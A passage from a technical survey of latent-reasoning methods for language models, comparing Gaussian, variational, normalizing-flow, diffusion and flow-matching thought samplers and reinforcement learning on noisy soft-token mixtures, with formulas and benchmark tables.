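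The hybrid needs frequent tokens in its chain. On the same Qwen3-8B, Coconut produced about 10 visible tokens per problem and scored 46.6% on MATH-500, so the hybrid gains its accuracy by giving up most of the compression. A model that reasons in six consecutive hidden states has no tokens between them to sample. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding Gumbel or Gaussian noise to TARPO's soft steps, and *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* says the natural next development is latent steps that can be sampled.

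## Latent reasoning models with an explicit probability density

When a model draws tokens inside a continuous chain, all its randomness comes from the vocabulary. Another approach is to train the model so that each thought is a random draw from a density the model computes. The Gaussian Thought Sampler is similar, but it perturbs the thoughts of a model that has already learned to reason deterministically. A model with its own density learns from worked solutions both what the next thought should be and how much it may vary. The simplest densities are easy to sample and evaluate but may fit the thoughts badly. More flexible densities can fit better, but calculating a thought's likelihood may then require a lot of computation or be impractical.

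### A Gaussian for each thought

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think Silently, Think Fast*, introduced CoLaR, which has a Gaussian output. A density needs example vectors to learn from, and CoLaR makes them out of written solutions. It takes $c$ consecutive tokens, adds their embeddings and divides by $\sqrt{c}$:

$$e^c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} \sum_{j=1}^{c} e_j$$

Dividing the sum of two unrelated embeddings by $\sqrt{2}$ leaves their variance unchanged, whereas averaging them would halve it, so the compressed vectors stay on the scale of the model's usual inputs. The value of $c$ changes at random during training so that the user can choose the degree of compression later.

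A small network called the latent head takes the last hidden state and predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every coordinate of the next compressed embedding. The model draws its next input from this Gaussian, as the Gaussian Thought Sampler does, so the likelihood of a draw again has a simple formula. The ordinary output head determines when the chain stops, so chains can differ in length.

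The main training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the compressed embeddings. The $\sigma$ that minimizes this loss equals the typical size of the prediction error, so the thoughts vary more where the next step is harder to predict, as sampled tokens do.

Tan and colleagues found that this loss fitted simpler arithmetic datasets poorly, and proposed an alternative that combines the squared error of a random draw with a reward for entropy. For one coordinate, averaging over the noise gives

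$$(\mu - e)^2 + \sigma^2 - \alpha \log \sigma$$

plus a constant, where $e$ is the target value and $\alpha$ is a setting. The minimum is at $\sigma = \sqrt{\alpha/2}$, whatever the question or the step. With $\alpha = 0.02$, for example, every coordinate gets a standard deviation of 0.1. The alternative loss therefore gives up the adaptive spread, and the model explores by a fixed amount, much as Coconut does with Gaussian noise.

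CoLaR was 14.1% more accurate than earlier latent methods at similar compression. Compared with written reasoning, its chains were 53.3% shorter and its accuracy was 4.8% lower. Because each thought has a likelihood, Tan and colleagues could train the model with GRPO. On the harder MATH problems, this raised accuracy by up to 5.4% and shortened the chains by 82.8%. The training spreads each solution's credit evenly over its steps, which favours short correct chains.

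Nobody has shown that hidden states are Gaussian, which is an obvious objection to modelling them that way. CoLaR avoids part of this objection by modelling compressed embeddings, but these are clearly not Gaussian either. With $c = 1$, every target is the embedding of a single token. If the next token is "subtract" with probability 0.6 and "add" with probability 0.4, the best-fitting Gaussian has its mean at 0.6 times the first embedding plus 0.4 times the second. This mean is the soft token, so CoLaR in effect samples a soft token plus noise, and the samples almost never match either embedding.

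The objection is weaker for a chain of several thoughts, since each step has to be Gaussian but the chain as a whole does not. Suppose the model predicts a mean of +5 for some coordinate of the second thought when the first thought is positive, and −5 when it is negative. Over many runs, the distribution of the second thought then has two peaks. A chain of Gaussians can therefore branch, but the model has to learn to use an earlier random draw to choose between methods.

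### A variational model

*ReGuLaR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also draws each thought from a Gaussian with a predicted mean and standard deviation. The researchers argue that adding up token embeddings groups words arbitrarily and loses meaning, so they don't give the model a fixed target vector. ReGuLaR learns its thoughts in the same way as a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses data into random vectors that a decoder can turn back into the data, while a penalty keeps the vectors close to a chosen distribution.

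The method splits a written solution into $K$ segments, one for each thought. For a word $r$ in segment $R_k$, the objective has two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z_k}\big[\log p(r \mid z_k)\big] - \text{KL}\big[\,p(z_k \mid x, z_{<k}) \,\|\, p(z_k \mid R_k)\,\big]$$

The first term rewards a thought $z_k$ from which the output head can predict the words of its segment. The second penalises the distance between two distributions of the thought. The model computes one from the question $x$ and the earlier thoughts. The other, called the prior, comes from the written segment. A separate part of the objective rewards a correct final answer.

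ReGuLaR builds the prior by rendering each segment as an image and passing it through the visual encoder of DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads text from images and can pack many words into one vector. A small trained network then maps the encoder's output into the space of thoughts. The images are needed only during training.

The two terms pull the noise in opposite directions. Predicting words is easier from a precise thought, so the first term favours a small $\sigma$. If the prior is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the means agree, the penalty per coordinate is

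$$-\log \sigma + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

which is 0 at $\sigma = 1$, 1.81 at 0.1 and 4.11 at 0.01. The penalty therefore keeps the thoughts from becoming deterministic, as long as the prior keeps its own spread.

The objective starts from a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the written reasoning, but it is no longer strictly a bound. The derivation allows the prior to depend only on the words before $r$, but in training it depends on the whole segment, including $r$. Wang and colleagues defend this choice as more informative and requiring much less computation. The derivation also predicts each word from the thought alone, so a thought has to encode which words its segment contains but not their order. Neither problem affects sampling or the likelihood of a sampled thought, which is as easy to compute as in CoLaR.

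ReGuLaR was more accurate than earlier latent methods, including CoLaR, and used very short chains. It also outperformed written reasoning in tests where the rendered solutions combined text with non-textual elements.

### A normalizing flow

A normalizing flow turns a simple density into a more complicated one by passing it through an invertible function. Suppose $z$ is a random number from a standard Gaussian and $y = 2z$. The values of $y$ spread over twice the range, so the density at each point is half as high. For any invertible function that produces $y$ from $z$, the change-of-variables formula is

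$$p(y) = p(z) \left| \det \frac{\partial z}{\partial y} \right|$$

where the determinant measures how much the function stretches or shrinks the space around that point. The likelihood is exact because every $y$ comes from exactly one $z$. In a variational autoencoder, by contrast, many different vectors could have produced the same text, and adding up all of them is impractical.

Tu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows*, apply the formula to continuous thoughts in a model called NF-CoT. A separate encoder first compresses a written solution into a code $e$ of 64 vectors with 2,560 numbers each. Five small invertible blocks convert the code into a second set of vectors, $u$, and the language model learns to predict these from left to right:

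$$p(u \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{64} \mathcal{N}\big(u_i;\ \mu(x, u_{<i}),\ \sigma^2(x, u_{<i})\big), \qquad \log p(e \mid x) = \log p(u \mid x) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial u}{\partial e}\right|$$

Computing a general determinant for 163,840 coordinates would take on the order of $10^{15}$ operations. Each block avoids this by letting a position depend only on itself and the positions on one side of it. The matrix of derivatives is then triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries.

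NF-CoT skips the five blocks when it answers a question. It draws each $u_i$ from its Gaussian, feeds it back, and writes the answer after the 64th thought. At this stage, it works like CoLaR, with one Gaussian per step. During training, the flow addresses the objection to Gaussians by reshaping the codes so that Gaussians fit them better. Rescoring a sampled thought takes almost no computation, since the log-likelihood depends only on the noise the model drew and on $\sigma$.

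Tu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 1.4 million programming examples and tested it on short Python problems from MBPP and HumanEval. For each benchmark, the table shows the average of the scores on the original test set and its stricter version.

| Method | MBPP and MBPP+ | HumanEval and HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.2% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuning on written solutions | 58.0% | 77.1% |
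| Latent codes predicted by squared error | 36.1% | 40.3% |
| Latent codes from diffusion (LaDiR) | 63.2% | 80.3% |
| NF-CoT | 78.0% | 82.1% |
| NF-CoT after reinforcement learning | 79.4% | 83.5% |

The model that learned the codes by squared error did much worse than the base model. A question can have several valid solutions, and predicting their average minimizes squared error, even though the average may not be a solution. NF-CoT's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is large on MBPP but only 5 points on HumanEval.

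With 128 attempts, NF-CoT's coverage rose from 78.3% to 97.5% on HumanEval+ and from 72.1% to 87.5% on MBPP+. The base model needed 128 attempts to cover 72.0% of MBPP+. Each attempt also samples the words of its answer at temperature 0.6, so the thoughts provide only part of the variety among attempts.

For a problem about a variant of the Fibonacci sequence, three draws of the latent thoughts led to three correct programs, which used a few running variables, a full table, and a recursive function that stored earlier results. Tu and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs on four problems. Average similarity was 0.469 for NF-CoT and 0.548 for the base model, but almost all of the difference came from one problem about checking dates.

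Tu and colleagues also added increasingly strong noise to the thoughts. At the highest noise level, the thoughts had a cosine similarity of 0.116 with the originals, yet accuracy on HumanEval fell only from 86.0% to 83.6%. They conclude that the thoughts determine which solution the model writes but not whether it succeeds. This is good for producing varied solutions, but it also suggests that the model does much of the problem-solving while it writes the answer.

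Reinforcement learning is possible because the policy ratio has a formula, but as with the Gaussian Thought Sampler, the number of coordinates makes the ratio extremely sensitive to small changes in the policy. Tu and colleagues calculate one ratio for the whole chain and clip it to between 0.8 and 1.2. If an update moves every mean by 0.05% of its standard deviation, the unclipped ratio is outside this range for about 31% of sampled chains. Even so, 150 training steps improved the model slightly on every benchmark.

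### Diffusion over a whole block of thoughts

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over several steps until a sample remains. In *LaDi-RL*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one to generate all 64 thoughts together. They argue that a problem may have several solution methods in separate regions of the latent space, and that a simple continuous policy would average them into nonsense. They start from LaDiR, an earlier diffusion model for latent reasoning, and train it with reinforcement learning.

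At each step, the network looks at the noisy block and estimates both the clean thoughts $\hat{x}_0$ and the noise $\hat{x}_1$. If $s$ is the noise level after the step, the next block is

$$x_s = (1-s)\,\hat{x}_0 + s\cos\left(\tfrac{\eta\pi}{2}\right)\hat{x}_1 + s\sin\left(\tfrac{\eta\pi}{2}\right)\epsilon$$

With $\eta = 0$, the step is deterministic, and with $\eta = 1$, fresh noise $\epsilon$ replaces all the estimated noise. The total amount of noise is the same in either case because the squares of the sine and cosine add up to 1.

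Given the previous block, $x_s$ is Gaussian, so each step has a simple likelihood. The likelihood of the finished thoughts is much harder to compute, because many sequences of noisy blocks could end in the same place:

$$p(x_0 \mid x) = \int p(x_1) \prod_{\text{steps}} p(x_s \mid x_{\text{previous}}, x)\; d(\text{noisy blocks})$$

Reinforcement learning does not need this integral, because it can use a separate policy ratio for each step. Kang and colleagues also simplify each step's log-likelihood by replacing $-\|x_s - \mu\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$ with $-\|x_s - \mu\|^2$, which makes its magnitude 50 times smaller when $\sigma$ is 0.1. This simplification avoids numerical problems and gives more influence to early, noisier steps, but the resulting policy ratio is no longer a true likelihood ratio.

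During training, a repulsive force also pushes apart the thoughts for the same question. The force is strongest in the early steps, and its bandwidth is the median distance between the thoughts. Because of this force, the attempts are no longer independent draws from the model's density. Removing it lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 4.1 points on three programming tests.

Kang and colleagues measured variety by having GPT-5 judge what share of the sampled solutions used distinct strategies. The results are averages over programming benchmarks with Qwen3-8B-Base.

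| Method | Accuracy | Coverage with 128 samples | Distinct strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.6% | 76.4% | 0.29 |
| GRPO on written reasoning | 67.7% | 73.2% | 0.18 |
| GRPO on Gumbel mixtures | 66.1% | 71.4% | 0.22 |
| GRPO on codes learned by squared error | 35.2% | 44.6% | 0.40 |
| LaDi-RL | 77.1% | 86.1% | 0.52 |

LaDi-RL had the highest accuracy, coverage and variety. The model that learned codes by squared error produced more distinct strategies than the base model but had much lower coverage, because most of its strategies didn't work. On six mathematics benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the accuracy gain was smaller. LaDi-RL scored 43.5%, compared with 41.0% for LaDiR without reinforcement learning and 37.7% for GRPO.

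Some of the programming gain comes from how LaDi-RL assigns rewards. A wrong program may result from a bad thought or from a mistake in writing out a good one, so the method generates several answers from each block of thoughts and scores the block by their average reward. Accuracy was 60.0% with one block and one answer per question, 68.5% with four blocks, and 77.1% with four answers for each of four blocks, although the latter two settings also used more samples.

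The failure of the squared-error model supports the argument against averaging, but it does not show that diffusion is necessary, because NF-CoT also works well with a single-peaked Gaussian at every step. The overall averages for NF-CoT and LaDi-RL are not comparable, because the two papers report very different LiveCodeBench scores for the same base model, 17.7% and 37.8% respectively. NF-CoT is faster than LaDiR. On HumanEval, Tu and colleagues measured 174 seconds to generate the thoughts with NF-CoT and 468 seconds with LaDiR, which used 30 denoising steps.

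### Flow matching

Ouali and colleagues use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, in their model FLaRe. Despite the similar name, flow matching works differently from the normalizing flow in NF-CoT. The network learns a velocity, which says how each point should move on its way from noise to a valid code. Starting from Gaussian noise $z$, FLaRe takes $S$ small steps:

$$z \leftarrow z + \frac{1}{S}\Big(v(z, t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[v(z, t, x) - v(z, t, \varnothing)\big]\Big)$$

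Here $v(z,t,x)$ is the velocity at time $t$ given the question, and $v(z,t,\varnothing)$ is the velocity without it. The guidance scale $w$, set to 4, amplifies the difference between the two. The code has only eight vectors of 512 numbers each, and all the randomness comes from the starting noise.

FLaRe never computes a likelihood. The steps do define a density, whose logarithm changes along the path according to how much the velocity spreads nearby points apart:

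$$\log p(z_1) = \log p(z_0) - \int_0^1 \nabla \cdot v \; dt$$

But computing the integrand exactly takes one derivative for each of the 4,096 coordinates, or about 82,000 derivatives over 20 steps. Random estimates take less computation but add error.

The model can turn a finished code into an answer directly, or a separate 3-billion-parameter decoder can write the code out as a solution. Ouali and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, using Llama 3.2 1B for FLaRe itself. In the second stage, the model is trained on those of its own thoughts that decode to correct answers.

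| Version | Single answer | Coverage with 16 samples | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, direct answer | 55.3% | 67.1% | 55.6% |
| Stage 1, decoded solution | 61.2% | 77.8% | 64.4% |
| Stage 2, direct answer | 59.1% | 66.2% | 58.2% |
| Stage 2, decoded solution | 62.6% | 77.3% | 64.4% |

Adding noise to Coconut and CODI raised coverage by less than 5 points for the same number of samples. FLaRe's headline gain of 16.6 points comes from decoded solutions, which take 959 milliseconds per question, compared with 267 for ordinary written reasoning. The model's direct answers gained 11.8 points after the first stage and 7.1 after the second, and majority voting either helped them very little or made them worse. With only two steps, the direct answer took 68 milliseconds and was right 57.4% of the time, close to the 59.3% for written reasoning in the same comparison.

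FLaRe's thoughts affect its answers. When Ouali and colleagues swapped in thoughts from twin questions, 40% of FLaRe's answers after stage 1 followed the swapped-in thought, compared with 32% for CODI. Among pairs where the model could solve both questions normally, the figures were 91% and 68%.

Their experiments also show that a density learned from worked solutions can only be as varied as those solutions. GSM8K-Aug nearly always has only one solution per question, so the model usually trains on one correct code for each. Adding alternative solutions raised direct accuracy from 51.9% to 54.0%, more than adding similar new questions did.

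Increasing the code from 8 to 32 vectors improved the reconstruction of written solutions from 96.8% to 99.4%, but direct accuracy fell from 47.1% to 25.4%. A more detailed code gives the model more to generate correctly. Adding random errors while training the encoder helped, since it taught the decoder to accept codes that were only approximately right.

FLaRe can also spread its attempts more evenly by coordinating their starting points. For $K$ attempts, it draws $K$ noise vectors, subtracts their average from each and rescales the results by $\sqrt{K/(K-1)}$. Each start is still an ordinary Gaussian draw, but together they sum to zero, so with two attempts the starts are exact opposites. In a test on 10,000 training questions with 16 attempts each, this step left the share of correct attempts at 93.1% and raised the median number of distinct solutions from one to two.

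### Temperature and nucleus sampling for vectors

Temperature has a direct equivalent for densities. Raising a Gaussian density to the power $1/T$ and rescaling it gives another Gaussian with the same mean and $T$ times the variance:

$$\left[\exp\left(-\frac{(h-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right]^{1/T} = \exp\left(-\frac{(h-\mu)^2}{2T\sigma^2}\right)$$

A temperature of 0.5 therefore multiplies the standard deviation by 0.71. NF-CoT's "noise temperature" multiplies the standard deviation itself, so its default of 0.9 corresponds to a temperature of 0.81 in the usual sense.

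Lowering the temperature of a token distribution makes the model choose the most probable token more often. Lowering the temperature of a Gaussian moves every sample towards the mean. If the mean lies between "subtract" and "add", a low temperature makes the samples blend the two more consistently instead of settling on one.

Diffusion and flow matching have no simple formula for changing the temperature of the finished thoughts. Users can scale the starting noise instead, but this gives the network inputs unlike those it saw in training. The setting $\eta$ in LaDi-RL is meant to add randomness during the sampling steps while leaving the overall amount of noise unchanged, so it is not a temperature.

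Nucleus sampling works less well. Its natural equivalent keeps the region of highest density that contains, say, 90% of the probability. For a standard Gaussian in one dimension, this removes everything more than 1.645 from the centre, which noticeably narrows the distribution. In 768 dimensions, the region is a ball of radius about 28.6, but nearly all samples lie about 27.7 from the centre, with 80% between 26.8 and 28.6. Removing the outermost 10% therefore lowers the average squared distance by only about 1%, as would a temperature of 0.99.

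A density cut-off can't separate sensible thoughts from nonsense, as a probability cut-off can for tokens, because in high dimensions a region can have high density but very little probability. The density at the centre is about $10^{167}$ times higher than at a typical sample, but the region near the centre is so small that samples practically never fall there. The shape of the learned density keeps the samples plausible.

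### Density values depend on the coordinates

A token's probability is the same however the programmer represents the token. A density is a probability per unit of volume, so it changes with the units. If every coordinate of a 768-dimensional thought doubles, the same probability covers $2^{768}$ times as much volume, and the log-density falls by 532:

$$\log p(2h) = \log p(h) - 768 \log 2$$

The thought contains the same information as before, and a model that halves it before use will give the same answer.

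Entropy depends on the units too. For a Gaussian with the same standard deviation in all $d$ coordinates, it is

$$H = \frac{d}{2} \log(2\pi e \sigma^2)$$

The differential entropy of an isotropic Gaussian with 768 coordinates is about 1,090 nats when $\sigma = 1$ and −679 nats when $\sigma = 0.1$. A differential entropy of zero has no special meaning, whereas a token distribution with zero entropy always yields the same token. A fall in differential entropy during training can still be a sign that exploration is shrinking, provided the coordinates stay fixed, but values from different models are not comparable.

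If chains have equal length, changing the units shifts every score by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. But CoLaR's chains vary in length, and each additional thought adds another shift, so whether a short chain scores higher than a long one can depend on the units. The same problem arises when a system adds the log-density of the thoughts to the log-probability of the answer.

A nonlinear change of coordinates can change how even single thoughts rank by probability density. Suppose $z$ has a standard Gaussian density, which peaks at 0, and $y = e^z$. The peak of $z$ corresponds to $y = 1$, but the density of $y$ peaks at about 0.37. The same choice of coordinates arises in NF-CoT, because its density over the codes $e$ includes a determinant that its density over $u$ does not. The most likely thought can therefore differ between the two densities.

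Rescaling the latent coordinates does not change policy ratios, because the old and new models use the same coordinates and the scaling factor cancels in the ratio. Densities are therefore safer for reinforcement learning than for choosing among finished trajectories.

### Which uses of the next-token distribution return

| Use | CoLaR and ReGuLaR | NF-CoT | LaDi-RL | FLaRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
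| Drawing trajectories | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adjusting the spread | Scale $\sigma$ | Scale $\sigma$ | Scale the starting noise | Scale the starting noise |
| Keeping draws plausible | Partly, with one peak per step | Learned, in a space shaped to fit | Learned through denoising | Learned through flow matching |
| Scoring | Simple formula | Simple formula | Only for the full sequence of noisy blocks | Possible but expensive |
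| Training | Policy ratio available | Policy ratio, very sensitive | Simplified ratio for each step | No ratio, trains on checked thoughts |

All five models can sample different trajectories while keeping their latent chains short. NF-CoT comes closest to the next-token distribution because it samples left to right and computes exact likelihoods. These properties would also suit GFlowNet training, which aims to sample trajectories in proportion to their reward. But an exact likelihood is not necessarily a useful score, because, as Tu and colleagues warn, it does not indicate whether a thought is correct. FLaRe computes no likelihoods but still improved by checking its own answers, so a model can learn from its exploration without a computable density.

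## Reinforcement learning on random token mixtures

A model with an explicit density over its thoughts must learn that density from worked solutions. Soft tokens avoid this stage because a pretrained model can already compute a mixture of token embeddings at every step. Once the mixture is random, reinforcement learning needs only questions and a way to check the answers. Butt and colleagues, mainly at Meta, trained models this way using Gaussian noise in September 2025, and most later methods use Gumbel noise. Each method's inventors report better coverage than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but other groups testing the same methods often got different results.

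### Why training needs randomness and a likelihood

Training tries to raise the expected reward $R(a)$ over randomly generated chains $\tilde{h}$ and answers $a$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R(a)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(a)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(\tilde{h} \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(a \mid \tilde{h}, x)\big)\Big]$$

This is the REINFORCE formula, from which GRPO and similar methods derive. A program can estimate the right-hand side by running the model several times and averaging. Randomness produces chains that earn different rewards, and the likelihood shows how to change the weights to make the better chains more common.

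With a deterministic chain, the first term disappears. Butt and colleagues avoided backpropagating through the whole chain to save memory, but without those gradients, a deterministic chain leaves only the answer tokens with direct training. *LEPO* tested this case on Qwen2.5-7B, where deterministic mixtures averaged 42.8% accuracy and 62.1% coverage with 32 samples. Random mixtures with their own training signal reached 45.3% and 69.5%.

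### Gaussian noise on the mixture

Butt and colleagues compute the ordinary soft token $h_t$ and add noise to every coordinate. The density of the noisy input is then a Gaussian centred on the clean one:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \sigma\epsilon_t, \qquad \log \pi(\tilde{h}_t \mid \tilde{h}_{<t}, x) = -\frac{\|\tilde{h}_t - h_t\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

The log-likelihood of a chain is the sum of these terms over its steps. The noisy input stays fixed during an update, while the clean mixture depends on the model's weights. Training moves the clean mixture towards noisy inputs that led to high rewards and away from those that led to low ones. Suppose one coordinate of the clean mixture is 0.40, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the noisy value is 0.52. The noisy value's log-likelihood is −0.72, leaving out the constant. If an update moves the clean value to 0.42, the log-likelihood rises to −0.50,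 which makes the noisy value about 1.25 times as likely.

The experiments compared three training methods. The first sampled ordinary tokens at temperature 1. The second added noise to soft tokens at temperature 0.5. The third added noise to "fuzzy" tokens, which use a temperature of 0.0001 to reduce the mixture to practically the top token's embedding. The noise was about a third of the typical size of a token embedding. Performance held up with noise as large as the embeddings themselves but dropped sharply at three times that size.

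The models were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, with chains of up to 512 steps. The training method, RLOO, sampled 32 attempts per question and compared each attempt's reward with the average of the other 31. The reward was 100 for a correct answer and 10 for a wrong answer in the requested format. Because the noisy chains contain no text, the program tracked the top token at each step and stopped the chain when those tokens spelled "The final answer is:".

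The table shows results on MATH-500 when the trained models reasoned in ordinary tokens. Each cell gives greedy accuracy followed by coverage with 32 samples, both as percentages.

| Model and training problems | Before training | Ordinary tokens | Fuzzy tokens | Soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MATH | 38.0 / 82.0 | 49.1 / 78.7 | 48.5 / 81.5 | 44.5 / 82.2 |
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 38.0 / 82.0 | 34.6 / 72.4 | 42.6 / 83.2 | 43.5 / 84.8 |
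| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 44.4 / 79.8 | 20.2 / 45.4 | 44.6 / 83.1 | 44.7 / 83.9 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 29.0 / 81.0 | 59.0 / 83.6 | 58.1 / 84.4 | 54.7 / 84.4 |

Butt and colleagues say the methods perform roughly equally on a single attempt and the noisy ones have better coverage. The single-attempt claim holds better for fuzzy tokens than for soft tokens, which trailed ordinary training by more than four points on both models trained on MATH. The coverage claim clearly holds for the Llama models. For Qwen, the noisy methods' advantage on MATH-500 was under a point, and on OlympiadBench, which is harder, ordinary training had slightly higher coverage than either noisy method.

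Most of the advantage comes from noisy training keeping coverage that ordinary training loses. Llama 3B covered 82.0% of MATH-500 before any training and 82.2% after training on MATH with soft tokens. Soft-token training also changed the model less in other ways. On ARC, the school science test, the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer rose from 2.86 to 3.19 after ordinary training on MATH, but only to 2.92 after soft-token training. Accuracy on ARC hardly changed with any of the methods.

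### Training in mixtures and answering in tokens

The trained models did best when they generated ordinary tokens at inference. Llama 3B, trained with soft tokens on GSM8K, solved 77.2% of that test's problems with greedy decoding of ordinary tokens and 74.5% with noiseless soft tokens. Given 32 samples per problem, it solved 97.9% of problems at least once with ordinary sampling and 94.2% with noisy soft tokens. Developers can therefore run the finished model without special software, and it still has a next-token distribution to which they can apply temperature and nucleus sampling.

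The benefit seems to come from learning under noise. If a mixture helped because it carried several lines of reasoning, removing the mixtures should hurt performance, but it did not. Fuzzy tokens are even stronger evidence against this explanation, because they contain almost no mixing and did about as well as soft tokens.

It is unclear how the model learns anything about its reasoning from fuzzy tokens. At a temperature of 0.0001, two tokens whose logits differ by only 0.01 have weights of practically 1 and 0. A small update leaves those weights unchanged at nearly every step, so the squared-distance term gives almost no gradient. Most of the learning may come from the answer tokens, while the noise only varies the reasoning before them. That would explain why fuzzy training changes the next-token distribution so little.

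### Policy ratios in high dimensions

Butt and colleagues used RLOO in a form that draws new attempts for every update and needs only the gradient of the log-likelihood. GRPO often makes several updates from the same attempts, which requires the policy ratio. This ratio becomes unstable when a step contains many random numbers.

Suppose an update shifts the mean of coordinate $i$ by $\delta_i$ standard deviations, and the noise in that coordinate was $\epsilon_i$. The log of the policy ratio for the step is

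$$\log \rho = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\delta_i \epsilon_i - \frac{\delta_i^2}{2}\right), \qquad \text{mean} = -\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \|\delta\|$$

A shift of 0.05 standard deviations is negligible in one coordinate, but the same shift in each of 2,048 coordinates gives $\|\delta\| = 0.05\sqrt{2048} \approx 2.26$. The log-ratio then has a mean of about −2.6 and a standard deviation of about 2.3. The usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 corresponds to log-ratios between −0.22 and 0.18, and only about 4% of steps fall inside it.

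About 85% of the ratios fall below the lower clipping bound. For failed attempts, clipping removes the gradient from those steps. For successful attempts, the gradient remains but is multiplied by a ratio that is typically about 0.08. The ratios still average exactly 1 because a few very large values balance the many tiny ones. By a standard measure of effective sample size, a thousand steps with these ratios are equivalent to about six fresh ones.

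Keeping the spread of the log-ratio at 0.1 would limit the shift to about 0.002 standard deviations per coordinate. The Gaussian Thought Sampler averages over coordinates instead. Another solution is to use fewer random numbers.

An experiment by Butt and colleagues gives some support to that solution. Llama 3B learned nothing useful when they added noise to all the logits, but when they kept only the top five and added noise to those, its accuracy on their validation problems rose during training. They suggest that noise in so many dimensions drowns out the reward. But the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation, because adding noise to the last hidden state also failed while adding it to an embedding worked, and in this model the two vectors are the same size.

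### Treating Gumbel noise as the action

Zheng and colleagues object to Gaussian noise for a different reason. Many different sets of token probabilities produce the same mixture, so we can't tell from a noisy input that worked well which token should have had more probability. Almost no noisy input is a mixture of a few tokens, because the noise points in directions those tokens' embeddings don't span.

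The Gaussian gradient is still correct, because the noisy input is what the model actually received and its density is exact. Credit also reaches the tokens, since the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $p_i$ is $(\tilde{h}_t - h_t)\cdot e_i/\sigma^2$, which is large when the noise happened to point along that token's embedding. But the noise carries very little information about any particular choice. Embeddings in Llama 3.2 3B have 3,072 coordinates. If two of them have equal length and are at right angles, noise a third as long typically moves the input only about 0.4% of the way from one to the other. Such noise practically never replaces "subtract" with "add", whereas a Gumbel draw does so about as often as ordinary sampling.

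SofT-GRPO, the method of Zheng and colleagues, therefore samples its mixtures with Gumbel-Softmax and treats the noise as the action. For every candidate token, the program stores the noisy score $g'_i = \log p_i + \epsilon_i$. Turning these scores into a mixture involves no further randomness, so it counts as part of the environment and needs no likelihood. After an update, the same score implies a different noise value, $g'_i - \log p_i^{\text{new}}$, and the Gumbel density shows how likely that value was. If $r_i$ is the new probability of token $i$ divided by the old one, the policy ratio simplifies to

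$$\rho = \prod_i r_i \exp\big(-(r_i - 1)\,e^{-\epsilon_i}\big)$$

Suppose "subtract", "add" and "divide" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their noise is 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3. An update then changes the probabilities to 0.54, 0.36 and 0.1. The factors for the three tokens are 0.985, 1.13 and 1, so the ratio, which is their product, is about 1.11. In ordinary sampling, the same noise would have selected "add", and the ratio would be 1.2.

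The product has few terms because SofT-GRPO keeps at most five tokens per step. If an update changes each of five probabilities by 5%, the log-ratio has a mean of about −0.006 and a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the ratio usually stays inside the clipping range.

### Results of SofT-GRPO

Zheng and colleagues trained three models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and ran each one 32 times on five benchmarks. Training took two to three times as long as ordinary GRPO. The table gives average accuracy and coverage in per cent.

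| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, SofT-GRPO | Coverage at 32, untrained | Coverage at 32, GRPO | Coverage at 32, SofT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.28 | 61.39 | 83.23 | 82.39 | 85.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.60 | 32.83 | 56.26 | 55.32 | 57.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.69 | 73.74 | 88.07 | 88.12 | 90.18 |

On average, SofT-GRPO beat GRPO by a negligible 0.13 points in accuracy and by 2.19 points in coverage. About 86% of the coverage gain comes from nine extra problems, counted across all three models, on the two AIME sets and AMC 2023.

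Zheng and colleagues also ran the 1.5B model 1,024 times on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Two of the four comparisons with GRPO were significant, with p-values of 0.0067 and 0.022, and the other two had p-values of about 0.13. This makes sampling luck a less likely explanation for the advantage, though the test didn't cover other problems or training runs. The advantage also remained when they sampled the GRPO model at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.4, so a poorly chosen temperature alone doesn't explain it.

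The extra coverage was of limited use without an answer checker. With majority voting over 32 attempts, the 1.5B model averaged 75.5% after SofT-GRPO and 70.9% after GRPO, but it had already scored 75.4% with ordinary tokens before either kind of training.

SofT-GRPO may keep more variety because each update adjusts several token probabilities instead of one. On the 7B model, entropy fell almost to zero under GRPO but stayed level or rose under SofT-GRPO. Llama averaged 712 reasoning steps per problem after SofT-GRPO, against 5,254 tokens after GRPO, with about the same accuracy, and nobody has explained the difference in length.

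Very little mixing took place because the Gumbel temperature was 0.1. At that temperature, even when two tokens are equally likely, the leading one gets more than 0.9 of the weight in about 89% of draws. Raising the temperature to 0.25 made training collapse, as did removing the nucleus cut-off that excludes unlikely tokens.

The published comparison of SofT-GRPO with the earlier method of Butt and colleagues exaggerates the difference between them. For Llama 3B trained on the same problems, it gives MATH-500 accuracy and coverage as 47.2% and 83.4% for SofT-GRPO, and 41.3% and 77.9% for the earlier method. The lower figures come from noisy soft tokens. Butt and colleagues had reported 46.5% and 83.3%, almost the same as SofT-GRPO, using fuzzy training, ordinary tokens at test time and chains of at most 512 steps.

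### Training without a density

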